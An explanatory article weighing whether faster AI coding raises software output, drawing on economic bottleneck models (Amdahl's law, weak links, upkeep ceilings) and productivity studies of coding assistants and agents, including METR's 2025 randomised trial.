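# Does AI coding speed limit software innovation? The evidence, including legacy code and maintenance

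## The claim and what it would take to test it

AI coding tools use large language models to write and change code from instructions in ordinary language. Early tools completed lines of code as a programmer typed. The tools of 2026 produce working code from a description of a task, and many professionals now write little code by hand. Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* surveyed more than 300 software developers, most of whom described a move from writing code to instructing AI agents.

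Writing code is one step in making software. People also have to choose what to build, check it, release it and keep it working for as long as anyone relies on it. Many practitioners and some economists argue that these other steps limit the speed of software innovation, so much faster coding changes less than it seems to. Others argue that coding did hold software back, and that AI is starting to speed up the other steps too. Innovation here means new software, or new features in existing software, that people use and benefit from.

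### From a complaint to years of support

In *Coding was never the bottleneck*, Yumashev describes how a feature begins at the software company Jitbit. Different customers keep reporting the same problem in different words until someone notices the pattern. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company sells help-desk software that turns every question from the public into a ticket. One client complains that the list is cluttered with tickets nobody can act on yet. Another forgets to follow up after a week, and a third keeps reminders in a spreadsheet. One button that hides a ticket until a chosen date would help all three.

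Before anyone writes code, the company has to decide whether it wants this button. That takes product judgement, the ability to choose which software or features are worth building. Yumashev's list of considerations includes competitors' solutions, pricing, design, whether the feature will make the product harder to learn, and whether it will break an old version that some customer still runs. If the company decides to build the button, the team writes a specification, a statement of what the feature must do. It has to settle details such as whether a hidden ticket should reappear if the member of the public writes again, and whose time zone applies.

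*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the steps that follow on GitHub, a platform where developers store code and work on it together. The work happens in the project's repository, which holds the code and its history. The team records the task as an issue in a shared list and assigns it to a developer. She works on a branch, a separate version of the code, so that her changes don't affect her colleagues' work. She saves her progress as commits, which are sets of related edits that have a short description and can be undone. One commit might add a date field to the database and another might add the button. When the feature works, she opens a pull request, a proposal to add her changes to the main version. Colleagues read the code, ask for corrections (perhaps hidden tickets are missing from the monthly report) and merge it. From time to time the team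 packages the code as a release, with a version number and a list of changes, and clients get the button, though some will never use it.

Coding speed is how fast a specified change becomes working code. Here it covers only the time between the issue and the pull request.

Maintenance is everything people do to software after its release: fixing faults, adapting it to changed surroundings, and improving or extending it. Upkeep is the part of maintenance that only keeps existing functions working. For example, if a government changes its daylight-saving rules, developers have to update the button to match. Yumashev asks whether each small improvement is worth "another setting we'd have to support for the next fifteen years".

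Now suppose that the developer was in a hurry and stored every date in the server's local time. The button works, but whoever moves the servers abroad will have to fix the dates first. The extra future work that a quick or poor solution causes is called technical debt. If she then leaves, and nobody has written tests or documentation, her colleagues may avoid changing that part at all. Legacy code is old software that is still in use but expensive or risky to change. An organisation's maintenance capacity is the amount of skilled attention it has for understanding, reviewing, repairing and updating existing software.

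### Three generations of tools

GitHub launched Copilot, an autocomplete tool, in June 2022. It suggests the next few lines of code, and the developer accepts or ignores them. Demirer and colleagues count it as the first widely adopted coding assistant of its kind. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT followed within months, but developers still had to copy code from the chat window into the project. In 2023, some programmers tried tools such as AutoGPT, which could write files and try again after a failure, but the models were too weak for this work. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reports that the best result at the time on SWE-bench, a test that uses real issues from software projects, was 1.96% of tasks.

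Supervised coding agents arrived in early 2025. A coding agent plans changes, edits several files, runs the code and corrects its own errors. With tools such as Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code, the developer watches the agent work, approves its edits and remains responsible for the result.

Autonomous agents work without a developer watching them. GitHub released one on May 19, 2025. A developer assigns it an issue as she would assign one to a colleague. The agent then finds the relevant code on a remote machine, edits it, runs tests and submits a draft pull request for a person to review. The line between supervised and autonomous use is blurry, since Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can run either way. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) reports a count by Li and colleagues of over 456,000 pull requests from five agents in six months.

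A common measure of what agents can do is the "time horizon" used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes about half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put it at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The confidence interval for the second figure was 5.3 to 66 hours. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relies on reporting by The Information to say that the best models could finish tasks of about a working week by November 2026.

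Those are mostly tasks with a checkable answer. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including two of the strongest available, real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those the companies observed. So agents can now take a great many tasks from issue to pull request, but they are much less dependable at deciding which issues to create.

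### What a binding constraint is

A binding constraint is the input whose increase would raise final output most. While it stays fixed, easing any other input changes little.

A team that can choose and specify eight good features a month, code four, and review and release five would ship four, because coding is the slowest stage. If an AI tool made coding ten times as fast, the team could code 40 features a month but would ship only five, because review and release would now be the slowest stage. Output would rise by 25%, and making coding even faster would not increase it further.

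With other starting numbers the same arithmetic gives quite different results, and this is where the argument about AI and software tends to go wrong. People run together three claims that correspond to three different teams:

| Claim about coding | Features the team can choose | Features it can code, before and after AI | Features it can review and release | Features shipped, before and after AI |
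|---|---|---|---|---|
| It was never the constraint | 4 | 10, then 100 | 6 | 4, then 4 |
| It was, and AI has moved the constraint elsewhere | 8 | 4, then 40 | 5 | 4, then 5 |
| It still is | 8 | 1, then 2 | 5 | 1, then 2 |

The last team gets the smallest speed-up in coding but the largest gain in output. It might be working on a huge old system where AI speeds up coding only a little, but where even a small speed-up raises output.

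The numbers are made up, and the rule is too strict. Developers move between stages, so they can use the hours AI saves on coding for review. Formal models of production also allow for in-between cases.

### Who holds which position

Yumashev comes close to the view that coding was never the constraint, saying that writing code "was almost never what slowed me down" and that the slow part was deciding whether a feature should exist. Bowley, in *Coding has never been the bottleneck*, extends this view to the punched-card era, when programmers submitted their work to a queue and waited hours or days to learn whether it ran. That example seems to count against the view. If coding speed means the time it takes to get working code, it includes the wait for a test run, and coding in the punched-card era was very slow.

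Bowley's other source, Fred Brooks, is better. Brooks wrote *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) after building large systems at IBM, and he emphasized coordination, communication and the coherence of a design. His book also answers *Writing code was hard, actually*, a post by the software vendor Promptless that dismisses the whole idea as convenient "revisionism" because, it claims, nobody was making the point in 2018. Brooks had made a similar point 43 years earlier, though he did not show that making code easier to produce would have made no difference.

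Yumashev's own essay does not keep to the strong version either. In it, Yumashev claims that the constraint moved, complaining that AI has replaced "the coding bottleneck" with a "maintenance firehose". Yumashev also grants that small teams can now attempt projects they could not justify before, so the cost of coding must have mattered for those projects. Perhaps coding rarely limited the speed of work already under way but still determined which projects people started. Yumashev sees a benefit in that, because bad ideas died by themselves when a feature took three weeks to build.

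An essayist on the website of htmx, a tool for building web pages, replies to the slogan that "certainly coding was at least part of the problem". The essayist says that part has shrunk, but understanding the code now takes more effort because a programmer who did not write it has to learn it afterwards by reading. *Coding Is Solved. Engineering Isn't* (Crawford-Marks, 2026) also argues that the constraint has moved, but to deciding what to build and learning from how people use it. Crawford-Marks calls a problem "solved" when it no longer limits the pace, even if the tools still make mistakes.

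In *The Final Bottleneck* (2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher argues that review is the new constraint. Ronacher cites one project, OpenClaw, which had more than 2,500 pull requests waiting, and compares this to the British textile industry, where faster weaving made yarn scarce and faster spinning then strained the supply of fibre. Ronacher ends the essay by suggesting nearly the opposite, that the bottleneck was Ronacher all along, as the person accountable for the code.

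People can agree that the constraint has moved and still disagree about the more important questions of how far away the next one lies and whether anyone can move that one too. If the team in the middle row of the table could review eight features instead of five, the same AI tool would double its output. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider these questions for society as a whole. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and human and organisational change to set the pace of the effects. But they treat finding a bottleneck as the start of the analysis. If clinical trials hold back new medicines more than drug discovery does, they want to know how to make trials faster.

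Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, is the person most associated with the opposite slogan, that coding is "solved". He explains why in *Head of Claude Code*, a February 2026 podcast from Lenny's Newsletter, according to its show notes. Fortune (2026) reported the prediction from that conversation that the title of software engineer would start to disappear within the year. Cherny was more careful in a later interview, Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*. He said coding is solved for the kind he does, on small and fairly new codebases, but not for the big, complicated codebases of customers such as NASA, where the models still make mistakes. Coding could therefore still be the constraint where there is the most old software. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its newest models helped its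 engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible" software migrations, meaning moves of existing software to a new language or platform.

Cherny also estimates that typing code used to take up perhaps half his day. Yumashev, who runs a business, puts the enjoyable coding at 5% of the work. If that coding took no time and they spent the saved hours on the rest of their work at the old pace, Cherny's output would at most double and Yumashev's would rise by about 5%. Both could be right about their own jobs. But these essays and interviews are opinions, some from people with AI products to sell, and they cannot show how software development as a whole responds when coding gets faster.

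### What to count, and what each claim predicts

Lines of code are the easiest output to count but among the least informative. Demirer and colleagues estimate that developers who adopted all three generations of tools produced 17.3 times as many lines and 1.3 times as many releases, so the size of the gain depends heavily on the measure. More lines can even be a bad sign, since the htmx essayist wants engineers to take pride in the code they remove. Releases are closer to innovation, though a release has no benefit if nobody installs it. Downloads and ratings are closer still, but they miss the software that companies write for their own use.

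Each claim predicts a different change in the amount of useful software, so measuring that amount can help test them. If coding was never the constraint, faster coding should barely change the amount. If the constraint has moved from coding to another stage, output should rise and then level off, with unfinished work piling up before a later stage or more weak ideas arriving from an earlier one. If coding is still the constraint, each further gain in coding speed should keep producing more software that people use. The answer may well differ between a new phone app and a bank's forty-year-old payment system, so an average over all software could hide the difference.

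Timing complicates the test. Cherny compares coding agents to the tractor, which was invented in the 1890s but did not outnumber horses on American farms until the 1960s, because early models were expensive, suited only some crops and took training to use. If coding agents follow a similar course, even a much faster one, a lack of growth in the amount of useful software in 2026 could mean that a stage other than coding is the bottleneck, or only that organisations have not yet rearranged their work around the tools.

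## What economic models predict when one stage speeds up

Eleven years after *The Mythical Man-Month*, Fred Brooks turned the complaint about coding into a claim that people could check with numbers. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) divided the difficulty of making software into essential and accidental parts. Essential difficulty lies in working out what information the software should keep, how its pieces relate and what should happen in every case. Accidental difficulty (in Aristotle's sense, roughly "incidental") lies in expressing that design in a programming language and getting it to run on a machine. For the button that hides a help-desk ticket, deciding whether the ticket should reappear when the member of the public writes again is essential work, while writing the line that compares two dates is accidental. Brooks wrote that "the hard thing about building software is deciding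 what to say, not saying it," and he thought the essential part was the larger one.

Brooks argued that the great advances in programming had all removed accidental difficulties. High-level languages, which spare programmers from dealing with the machine's bits and registers, had raised productivity at least fivefold by most observers' estimates. Time-sharing, which gives many people quick responses from one computer, ended the long waits of the punched-card era. Brooks therefore thought that coding had been the constraint in the 1950s, but that by 1986 there was much less to gain from speeding it up.

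Brooks forecast that no single development would make programmers ten times as productive within ten years. Eliminating all accidental work would raise productivity tenfold only if that work made up at least nine-tenths of the total, and he didn't believe it did. Nine years later, in a chapter answering the essay's critics, Brooks (1995) wrote that measurement could settle how large the accidental share was. He put it at about half or less, but stressed that this was only his opinion. If it is half, a tool that removes only accidental work can at most double productivity.

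Coding includes some essential work as well as accidental work. A developer who turns a specification into code still decides how to arrange the data and what to do in cases the specification missed, and Brooks counted fault repair as partly essential and partly accidental. An agent that takes a task from issue to pull request therefore does some essential work too. Dan Luu, in *Against essential and accidental complexity*, objects to the division altogether.

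A bigger problem with quoting Brooks against AI is that he listed rapid prototyping among the most promising ways to attack the essential difficulty. He argued that clients cannot specify a modern product completely and correctly until they have tried some versions of it. Faster coding makes prototyping faster, and a team that can build three versions of the button in an afternoon can show clients all three before choosing one. This would improve the decision about what to build, which Brooks called the hardest single part of the job. His arithmetic leaves out this effect because it treats the two kinds of work as separate.

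### Amdahl's law

Luu describes Brooks's arithmetic as an Amdahl's law argument. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the point in 1967 about machines that can speed up only part of a calculation. If a share f of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose coding takes up 25% of the work on a feature. If coding becomes twice as fast, the team finishes about 14% more features in the same time, since 1/(0.75 + 0.125) is about 1.14. If coding becomes infinitely fast, the team finishes about 33% more, since 1/0.75 is about 1.33.

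The 1.33 limit applies only to a tool that does nothing except write code. If testing and review take up another 25% of the work, and AI doubles the speed of those tasks as well as coding, output would be 1.33 times as high, the same gain as from infinitely fast coding alone. If coding, testing and review all became instantaneous, output would double. But if AI doubles coding speed while testing and review take one and a half times as long, perhaps because colleagues have to work through code that none of them wrote, the total time is 0.5 + 0.125 + 0.375 = 1, the same as before.

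The law assumes that every feature needs the same mix of work as before, and that people can spend the hours they save on the next feature. A coder who saves an hour but spends it waiting for a reviewer produces nothing extra. The law also leaves out projects that nobody would have started at the old cost, and even Yumashev concedes that AI makes a difference there.

The formula is arithmetic, so observations can refute only particular uses of it. If a team that spent 25% of its time on coding adopted a coding tool and then finished features twice as fast, either the 25% figure was wrong or the tool had sped up other steps too. Brooks set a higher bar for his own forecast, saying he would believe in a silver bullet when an independent user reported a tenfold improvement from one method, tool or product.

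### Weak links

Amdahl's law adds up the time each stage takes. Economists more often ask how much a plentiful input can make up for a scarce one. Their usual example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after record cold made its rubber seals, called O-rings, brittle. The quality of the other parts could not make up for the brittle seals. Partly inspired by the accident, Michael Kremer published an "O-ring" theory of economic development in 1993, and Charles Jones developed the idea in 2011 as "weak links".

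*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI. People now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix (a standard step in many calculations) almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Brooks made a similar point about deciding what to say and saying it, and forty more years of faster machines now support it.

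The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily one input can replace another. A team with too few reviewers could make up for it by writing more code if σ is above 1, but mostly can't if σ is below 1. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the US economy with σ below 1 for all tasks. Every task is then essential, and total output stays finite even with an infinite amount of some tasks.

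Software spending is about 2% of the US economy, according to *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay. At Jones's usual value for σ, 0.5, an unlimited supply of something with a spending share of s multiplies total output by 1/(1 − s). For software, that is 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. This calculation assumes that software keeps doing the jobs it does now. If it takes over tasks that people do today, the gain could exceed 2%.

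Jones and Tonetti also find that most past growth came from automating new tasks. They consider a scenario in which no new tasks were automated after 1950 but machines kept improving at their actual pace. In that scenario, the private business sector loses essentially all its growth in productivity (output beyond what extra labour and capital explain) between 1950 and 2023. Growth required automating some of the tasks that were holding output back, as well as improving the machines for tasks already automated. For software, this suggests that making a fast coding tool faster helps much less than bringing AI into a stage that people still do by hand.

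Jones and Tonetti's simulation puts output per person only 4% above its old trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060, which is less than many people in AI expect. These figures are shaky. They come from a January 2026 draft that Jones and Tonetti call very preliminary. The two estimated how many tasks were automated in each period by asking ChatGPT, and they describe this as the weak link in their results.

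Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously economists take weak links. But one can accept weak links and still expect fast growth. Bayesian Investor, a blogger who had heard Jones speak, notes in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) that Jones's fastest scenario has the economy growing by 13% a year by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30%, predicting that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. A slow human task limits output only while a human is doing it, so a forecast depends heavily on how soon AI can do the remaining tasks. The models take that date as an input or estimate it from the past.

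### Software production in layers

Demirer and colleagues apply the weak-link idea to a single industry. They describe software production as six layers: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. At every layer above the first, someone has to combine the output of the layer below with new work, such as checking, coordinating and making design decisions. Even good lines of code don't become a pull request until someone has assembled them and checked that they fit together.

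In the model, AI can help with that effort in two ways. It can augment a developer, who then gets more done per hour, or it can partly automate the layer by producing output that a person then has to review. If a reviewer can check five AI-written changes an hour, the team gets five usable changes an hour from that reviewer, even if the agent writes fifty. To raise that number, the AI has to produce better output that takes less time to check. The human limit disappears from that layer only when nobody needs to check the output.

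Autocomplete helps developers only at the lowest layer. Supervised agents produce lines and files and help developers with commits and pull requests, for example by summarising changes. Autonomous agents produce all four. In the model, none of the tools helps with the top two layers, projects and releases.

Now suppose that AI multiplies the output of one layer by A while the effort at the next layer stays the same. The next layer's output rises by a factor of

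[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how much a layer depends on the one below. If θ is 0.5, then 1% more input from below gives about 0.5% more output, at least for small changes. If σ is below 1, the gain has a ceiling however large A becomes:

(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. With θ at 0.5, unlimited code can raise the next layer's output 1.26-fold if σ is 0.25, twofold if σ is 0.5 and eightfold if σ is 0.75. At 1 or above there is no ceiling. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at about 0.25 from GitHub data, which would make the stages strong complements. The following figures apply their formula with σ at 0.25 and the same θ at every layer:

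| Change | Result | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many lines of code | Output of the next layer | 1.21-fold | 1.68-fold |
| Unlimited lines of code | Output of the next layer | 1.26-fold | 2.15-fold |
| Unlimited lines of code | Releases, five layers up | 1.01-fold | 1.35-fold |
| Twice as many pull requests | Releases, two layers up | 1.09-fold | 1.51-fold |

When θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code achieves most of what unlimited code could, so a team that has doubled its coding speed has little to gain from doubling it again. The bottom two rows show that the effect on releases also depends on the stage where a tool is used. A gain in lines of code passes through five layers before it reaches releases, and it shrinks at each one because the human effort there has not grown. A gain in pull requests passes through only two, so doubling the number of finished pull requests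 increases releases more than unlimited code would.

All these figures assume that people keep putting the same effort into each layer. Demirer and colleagues call this a significant simplification, made because the full problem has no neat solution. For a team that splits its effort equally between coding and review, with θ at 0.5 and σ at 0.25, output rises to 1.26 times its original level if coding suddenly takes no time and the coders sit idle. If the coders all become reviewers, and are as good at it as their colleagues, review effort doubles and output rises to 2.52 times its original level, twice as high as when the coders sit idle.

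In the model behind METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, researchers can move their time between coding and other work. If they produce eight times as much code as before, their overall gain in the model is about 2.8-fold, almost regardless of σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two. When code and other work are complements, researchers shift hours away from coding, so each remaining hour of coding must have sped up more than eightfold to explain the extra code. But the extra code is also worth less to them, and the two effects nearly cancel because the increase in code is close to eightfold. The result therefore doesn't show that σ is unimportant in general, but it shows how much the estimated gain can change when people can reallocate their time.

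In this model, gains shrink from one layer to the next whatever the value of σ, so finding that they shrink is not enough to confirm the weak-link account of software. The value of σ affects how they shrink. If the layers are complements, the first layer above the code should absorb most of the gain, and each later layer should absorb a smaller share of what remains. Evidence that each layer absorbed a larger share than the one before would count against the account, because it would mean the layers are substitutes. A simpler refutation would be a tool that helps only with writing lines of code, whose users kept publishing more releases as their code output grew, without levelling off and without extra effort at the later layers.

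### Adding upkeep

The models of software production so far compare a team before and after it gets a tool. They leave out what happens to the code afterwards, when someone has to keep it working. The software consultant James Shore, in *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs*, argues that this is where faster coding goes wrong. (By maintenance Shore means only upkeep.)

Shore supposes that each month of writing code leads to ten days of upkeep in the first year and five days in every year after that. A group of developers might plausibly guess these numbers, but they are not survey results. At those rates, a team spends more than half its time on upkeep after 31 months. Halving the upkeep delays that point to month 68, and doubling the upkeep moves it up to month 10.

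Suppose the team adopts an agent after three years and doubles its coding speed. If the new code needs as much upkeep as the old, the team's rate of new work falls back to its earlier level after 19 months. If the agent's code needs twice as much upkeep, this happens after only five months, and the team then does worse than if it had never used the agent. Giving up the agent makes things worse for a while, because the team loses the extra speed but still has to maintain the code the agent wrote. Shore's rule is that upkeep per unit of code has to fall by the same factor that coding speed rises, so a team that doubles its speed has to halve the upkeep each unit of code needs.

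Shore's evidence comes mostly from experience as a consultant to late-stage startups, where Shore kept meeting teams that had become very slow five to nine years in. Shore admits these companies were not quite as badly off as the model implies, perhaps because they left some faults unfixed, hired more people or rewrote everything.

A simple equation, which is an illustration and not Shore's own spreadsheet, shows where the rule comes from and how far it goes:

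dS/dt = p(L − mS)

S is the amount of code in use and L is the number of developers. Each unit of code takes m developers to maintain, so mS developers maintain existing code and the other L − mS are free to write new code. Each developer writing new code adds p units a month, so the amount of code grows by p(L − mS) units a month.

Growth stops when upkeep occupies everyone, which happens when S reaches L/m. That ceiling does not depend on coding speed, so faster coding gets a team there sooner without raising it.

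Take ten developers who start with no code, and let each unit need 0.02 developers, so that one person can look after fifty units. The ceiling is 500 units. A slow team writes one unit per free developer per month, and a fast team writes two. The fast team starts by adding 20 units a month against the slow team's 10, but its upkeep grows faster too. After about 35 months both teams are adding five units a month, and from then on the fast team adds less than the slow one:

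| Team | Ceiling | Code in use after 35 months | New code per month at that point | Code in use after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 500 | 250 | 5 | 455 |
| Twice as fast, same upkeep per unit | 500 | 375 | 5 | 496 |
| Twice as fast, double upkeep per unit | 250 | 234 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Twice as fast, half the upkeep per unit | 1,000 | 500 | 10 | 909 |

The bottom row shows Shore's rule, which holds exactly. A team that codes twice as fast and halves its upkeep per unit of software always has twice as much software as the slower team.

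In the second row, upkeep per unit is the same for both teams, so the fast team always has more software than the slow one, and its users get it earlier. It spends more of its time on upkeep because it has more to look after, but this is not the disaster that Shore describes as "permanent indenture". Over the life of the two systems, the head start is worth as much as having the complete 500-unit system for an extra 25 months, which could be decisive for a startup. The fast team does lose out in the third row, where faster coding comes with worse code. It falls behind the slow team in total after about 30 months and stays behind.

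The equation assumes that upkeep per unit stays constant, but Brooks thought that software's complexity grows much faster than its size, and Meir Lehman argued that systems also become more complex with age unless people work to prevent it. If upkeep per unit rose with size, the ceiling would be lower but still wouldn't depend on coding speed. It would depend on coding speed if faster coding made the code harder to understand. Peter Naur held that a program's real design exists in the minds of the people who wrote it, and developers who accept an agent's code without studying it may never acquire that knowledge.

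The equation also assumes that no code goes out of use. If 1% of the code disappears each month because its users have moved on, the slow team levels off at 333 units and the fast team at 400, so coding speed now makes a permanent difference of 20%. A team can also choose which code to retire. If it can maintain only 500 units, it can still replace the worst of them with better ones, so faster coding lets it improve the software without making it larger.

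Shore points out that AI may help with upkeep directly. An agent that finds and fixes faults could reduce the human time each unit needs, even if the code is no better. In the example, an agent that cut upkeep time per unit by a fifth would raise the ceiling from 500 to 625 units, while one that made coding a hundred times as fast would leave it at 500.

The assumption of a fixed staff may be the most important. It fits an open-source project with a few volunteers or a government department with a set budget, but a company whose software sells can hire more developers. If every unit of code earns enough to pay for more developers than its upkeep requires, the code base has no maximum size and grows at a rate proportional to coding speed. Upkeep would then mainly limit software that earns little.

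To refute the upkeep model, a study would have to follow teams of constant size for several years. The model would be wrong about these teams if the share of time they spent on upkeep stayed flat as their code grew, even though upkeep per unit of code had not fallen. It would also be wrong if teams that adopted fast coding tools kept adding more new code each month than similar teams without them, long after their measured upkeep implied they should have slowed down. A study of the first year could not show either result, because even a team that began a new project with a supervised agent in early 2025, and whose code needed as much upkeep as in this example, would not reach the crossing point until about the start of 2028.

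## How much of the work is coding, and how much AI speeds it up

To apply Amdahl's law, we need to know what share of the work is coding and how much faster AI makes that part. Researchers have measured both, but their results depend on what they count as coding, so people can easily combine a share and a speed-up that refer to different work.

### The share of time that goes into coding

In the summer of 2024, Kumar, Goel and colleagues asked 6,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers in India and the United States how many hours they had spent on each of sixteen activities in the past working week (*Time Warp*, 2025). The 484 who completed the survey reported spending about 11% of their time coding new features. Meetings and other communication took 12%, debugging 9%, designing systems 6% and reviewing colleagues' code 5%.

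Only 8% of those invited completed the survey, respondents relied on memory, and Microsoft was in the middle of a security push at the time. The 11% is also probably a median (the middle developer's figure) rather than an average. Average shares would add up to 100%, but the five largest activities total only 43% and the other eleven can't exceed 5% each, so the sum is at most 98%. It is probably lower, because several of the eleven took very little time. Coding time varied widely, and if a minority of developers code for most of the week, the average share would be higher than 11%.

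These developers wanted to spend about 20% of their week coding. When Kumar and colleagues asked which tasks they would most like to automate, the most common answer was documentation, followed by setting up development environments and then tests. Coding new features was not among the eighteen categories listed. This doesn't show that coding was quick, because the question also asked about repetitive work, and people may not want to automate the part of the job they enjoy.

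*Today Was a Good Day* (Meyer et al., 2019), an earlier Microsoft survey with 5,971 responses, also found that developers spend little of their time on development itself. The mix of work depended on the stage of a project. Meetings and interruptions were unproductive during development, but common and constructive during planning, specification and release.

For *Measuring Program Comprehension* (2018), Xia, Bao and colleagues recorded what 78 professional developers did on their computers over 3,148 working hours, rather than relying on memory, and estimated that understanding programs took about 58% of the time. This overlaps with several of the activities in the Microsoft surveys, because a developer has to read code to add a feature, find a fault or review a colleague's change. Whether it counts as coding matters a great deal when estimating AI's effect. An agent that reads the old code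 and makes the change could save much of that time, but if the developer still has to understand the result before approving it, the saving could be small.

Other figures are weaker evidence. Dubach (2026), a blogger, puts writing code at 25% to 35% of the software lifecycle. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, assumes 50% for AI researchers because that was roughly the middle of the answers Kwa got from asking people. The 69% for coding in *Reel Life vs. Real Life* (2021) is a share of survey respondents, not of their time.

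The table applies Amdahl's law to the range. The right-hand column shows total output relative to output before the speed-up, assuming the rest of the work takes as long as it did.

| What counts as coding | Share of time | Coding twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New features only, from Kumar and colleagues | 11% | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| New features and debugging, from Kumar and colleagues | about 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
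| The top of Dubach's range | 35% | 1.21 | 1.46 | 1.54 |
| Kwa's assumption for AI researchers | 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |

If coding means just typing new features, even a perfect tool would raise output by only an eighth, but the expected gain could be several times that if coding includes everything a coding agent does between issue and pull request.

The coding share used in Amdahl's law also has to be the share from before the tool arrived. Amy Deng of METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with an agent and four hours in meetings. If the agent makes coding four times as fast, the same work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours without it, so Deng puts the total speedup at 2.5-fold. Amdahl's law gives only 1.6-fold with the current coding share of 50%, but it also gives 2.5-fold with the old share of 80% (16 of 20 hours). A survey of developers who already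 use agents could therefore understate how much of their work was coding before they had them.

### Early trials of autocomplete

The first well-known measurement of the speed-up came from an artificial exercise. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked 95 developers to write a web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot took 55.8% less time than the control group, so they worked about 2.3 times as fast. But this was one short exercise with a very basic server, the developers could see the tests it had to pass, and Copilot's training data probably included many similar programs.

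Cui and colleagues tested Copilot with developers doing their ordinary jobs. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), their randomised trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company found an average gain of 26%. Junior developers gained the most, while senior developers who knew their codebase gained little or nothing. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites a separate analysis by Cui and colleagues, in which weekly pull requests rose by 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture.

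The 26% is already a gain in output over whole working weeks, so it should not be used as the coding speed-up in Amdahl's law, but it can be used to check the formula. If coding takes 35% of the time and becomes 2.3 times as fast, output rises by about 24%, close to the 26% that Cui and colleagues found. If coding takes only 11% of the time, no coding tool could raise output by more than 12%. So either coding in the broad sense took up far more than 11% of these developers' time, or the number of pull requests overstates what they achieved.

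The second possibility is a real problem because a developer who splits one change into two pull requests doubles the count without doing more work. Several of the people who ran these trials also had a stake in the result, since they worked for Microsoft or for GitHub, which Microsoft owns.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

METR's 2025 trial avoided both problems. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, lists it as the first independent randomised trial among the studies it covers. For the trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks,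 such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI on each task. They paid the developers $150 an hour. The developers reported their own times and usually recorded their screens.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours on average. They could use AI on 136 of them, chosen by coin flip, and for these they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models of early 2025. The tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer than the others (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The times include corrections after a colleague's review, so in Amdahl's terms the speed-up (here a slowdown) applies to everything the developer does from issue to merged pull request, including reading and debugging.

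The interval only just excludes zero, so the trial is not strong evidence of a large slowdown, but it is much stronger evidence against the speedup people had expected. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, while economics experts had predicted a 39% cut and machine learning experts a 38% cut. Even after finishing, the developers believed AI had cut their time by 20%. They could tell long tasks from short ones fairly well (their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times), but they misjudged how AI affected those times.

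Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI and may have overused it. They already knew their projects very well, and the projects were large and complicated. The models' output was unreliable, and the models lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and three-quarters of them said they read every line it wrote. One spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI before discarding everything and solving it by hand.

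AI seemed to help more with unfamiliar work. A developer using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points, such as when someone commits code) for the first time thought AI had saved three hours. This fits the larger gains among junior developers in Cui and colleagues' trials. But the subgroups in METR's trial are very small, and Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any one of them.

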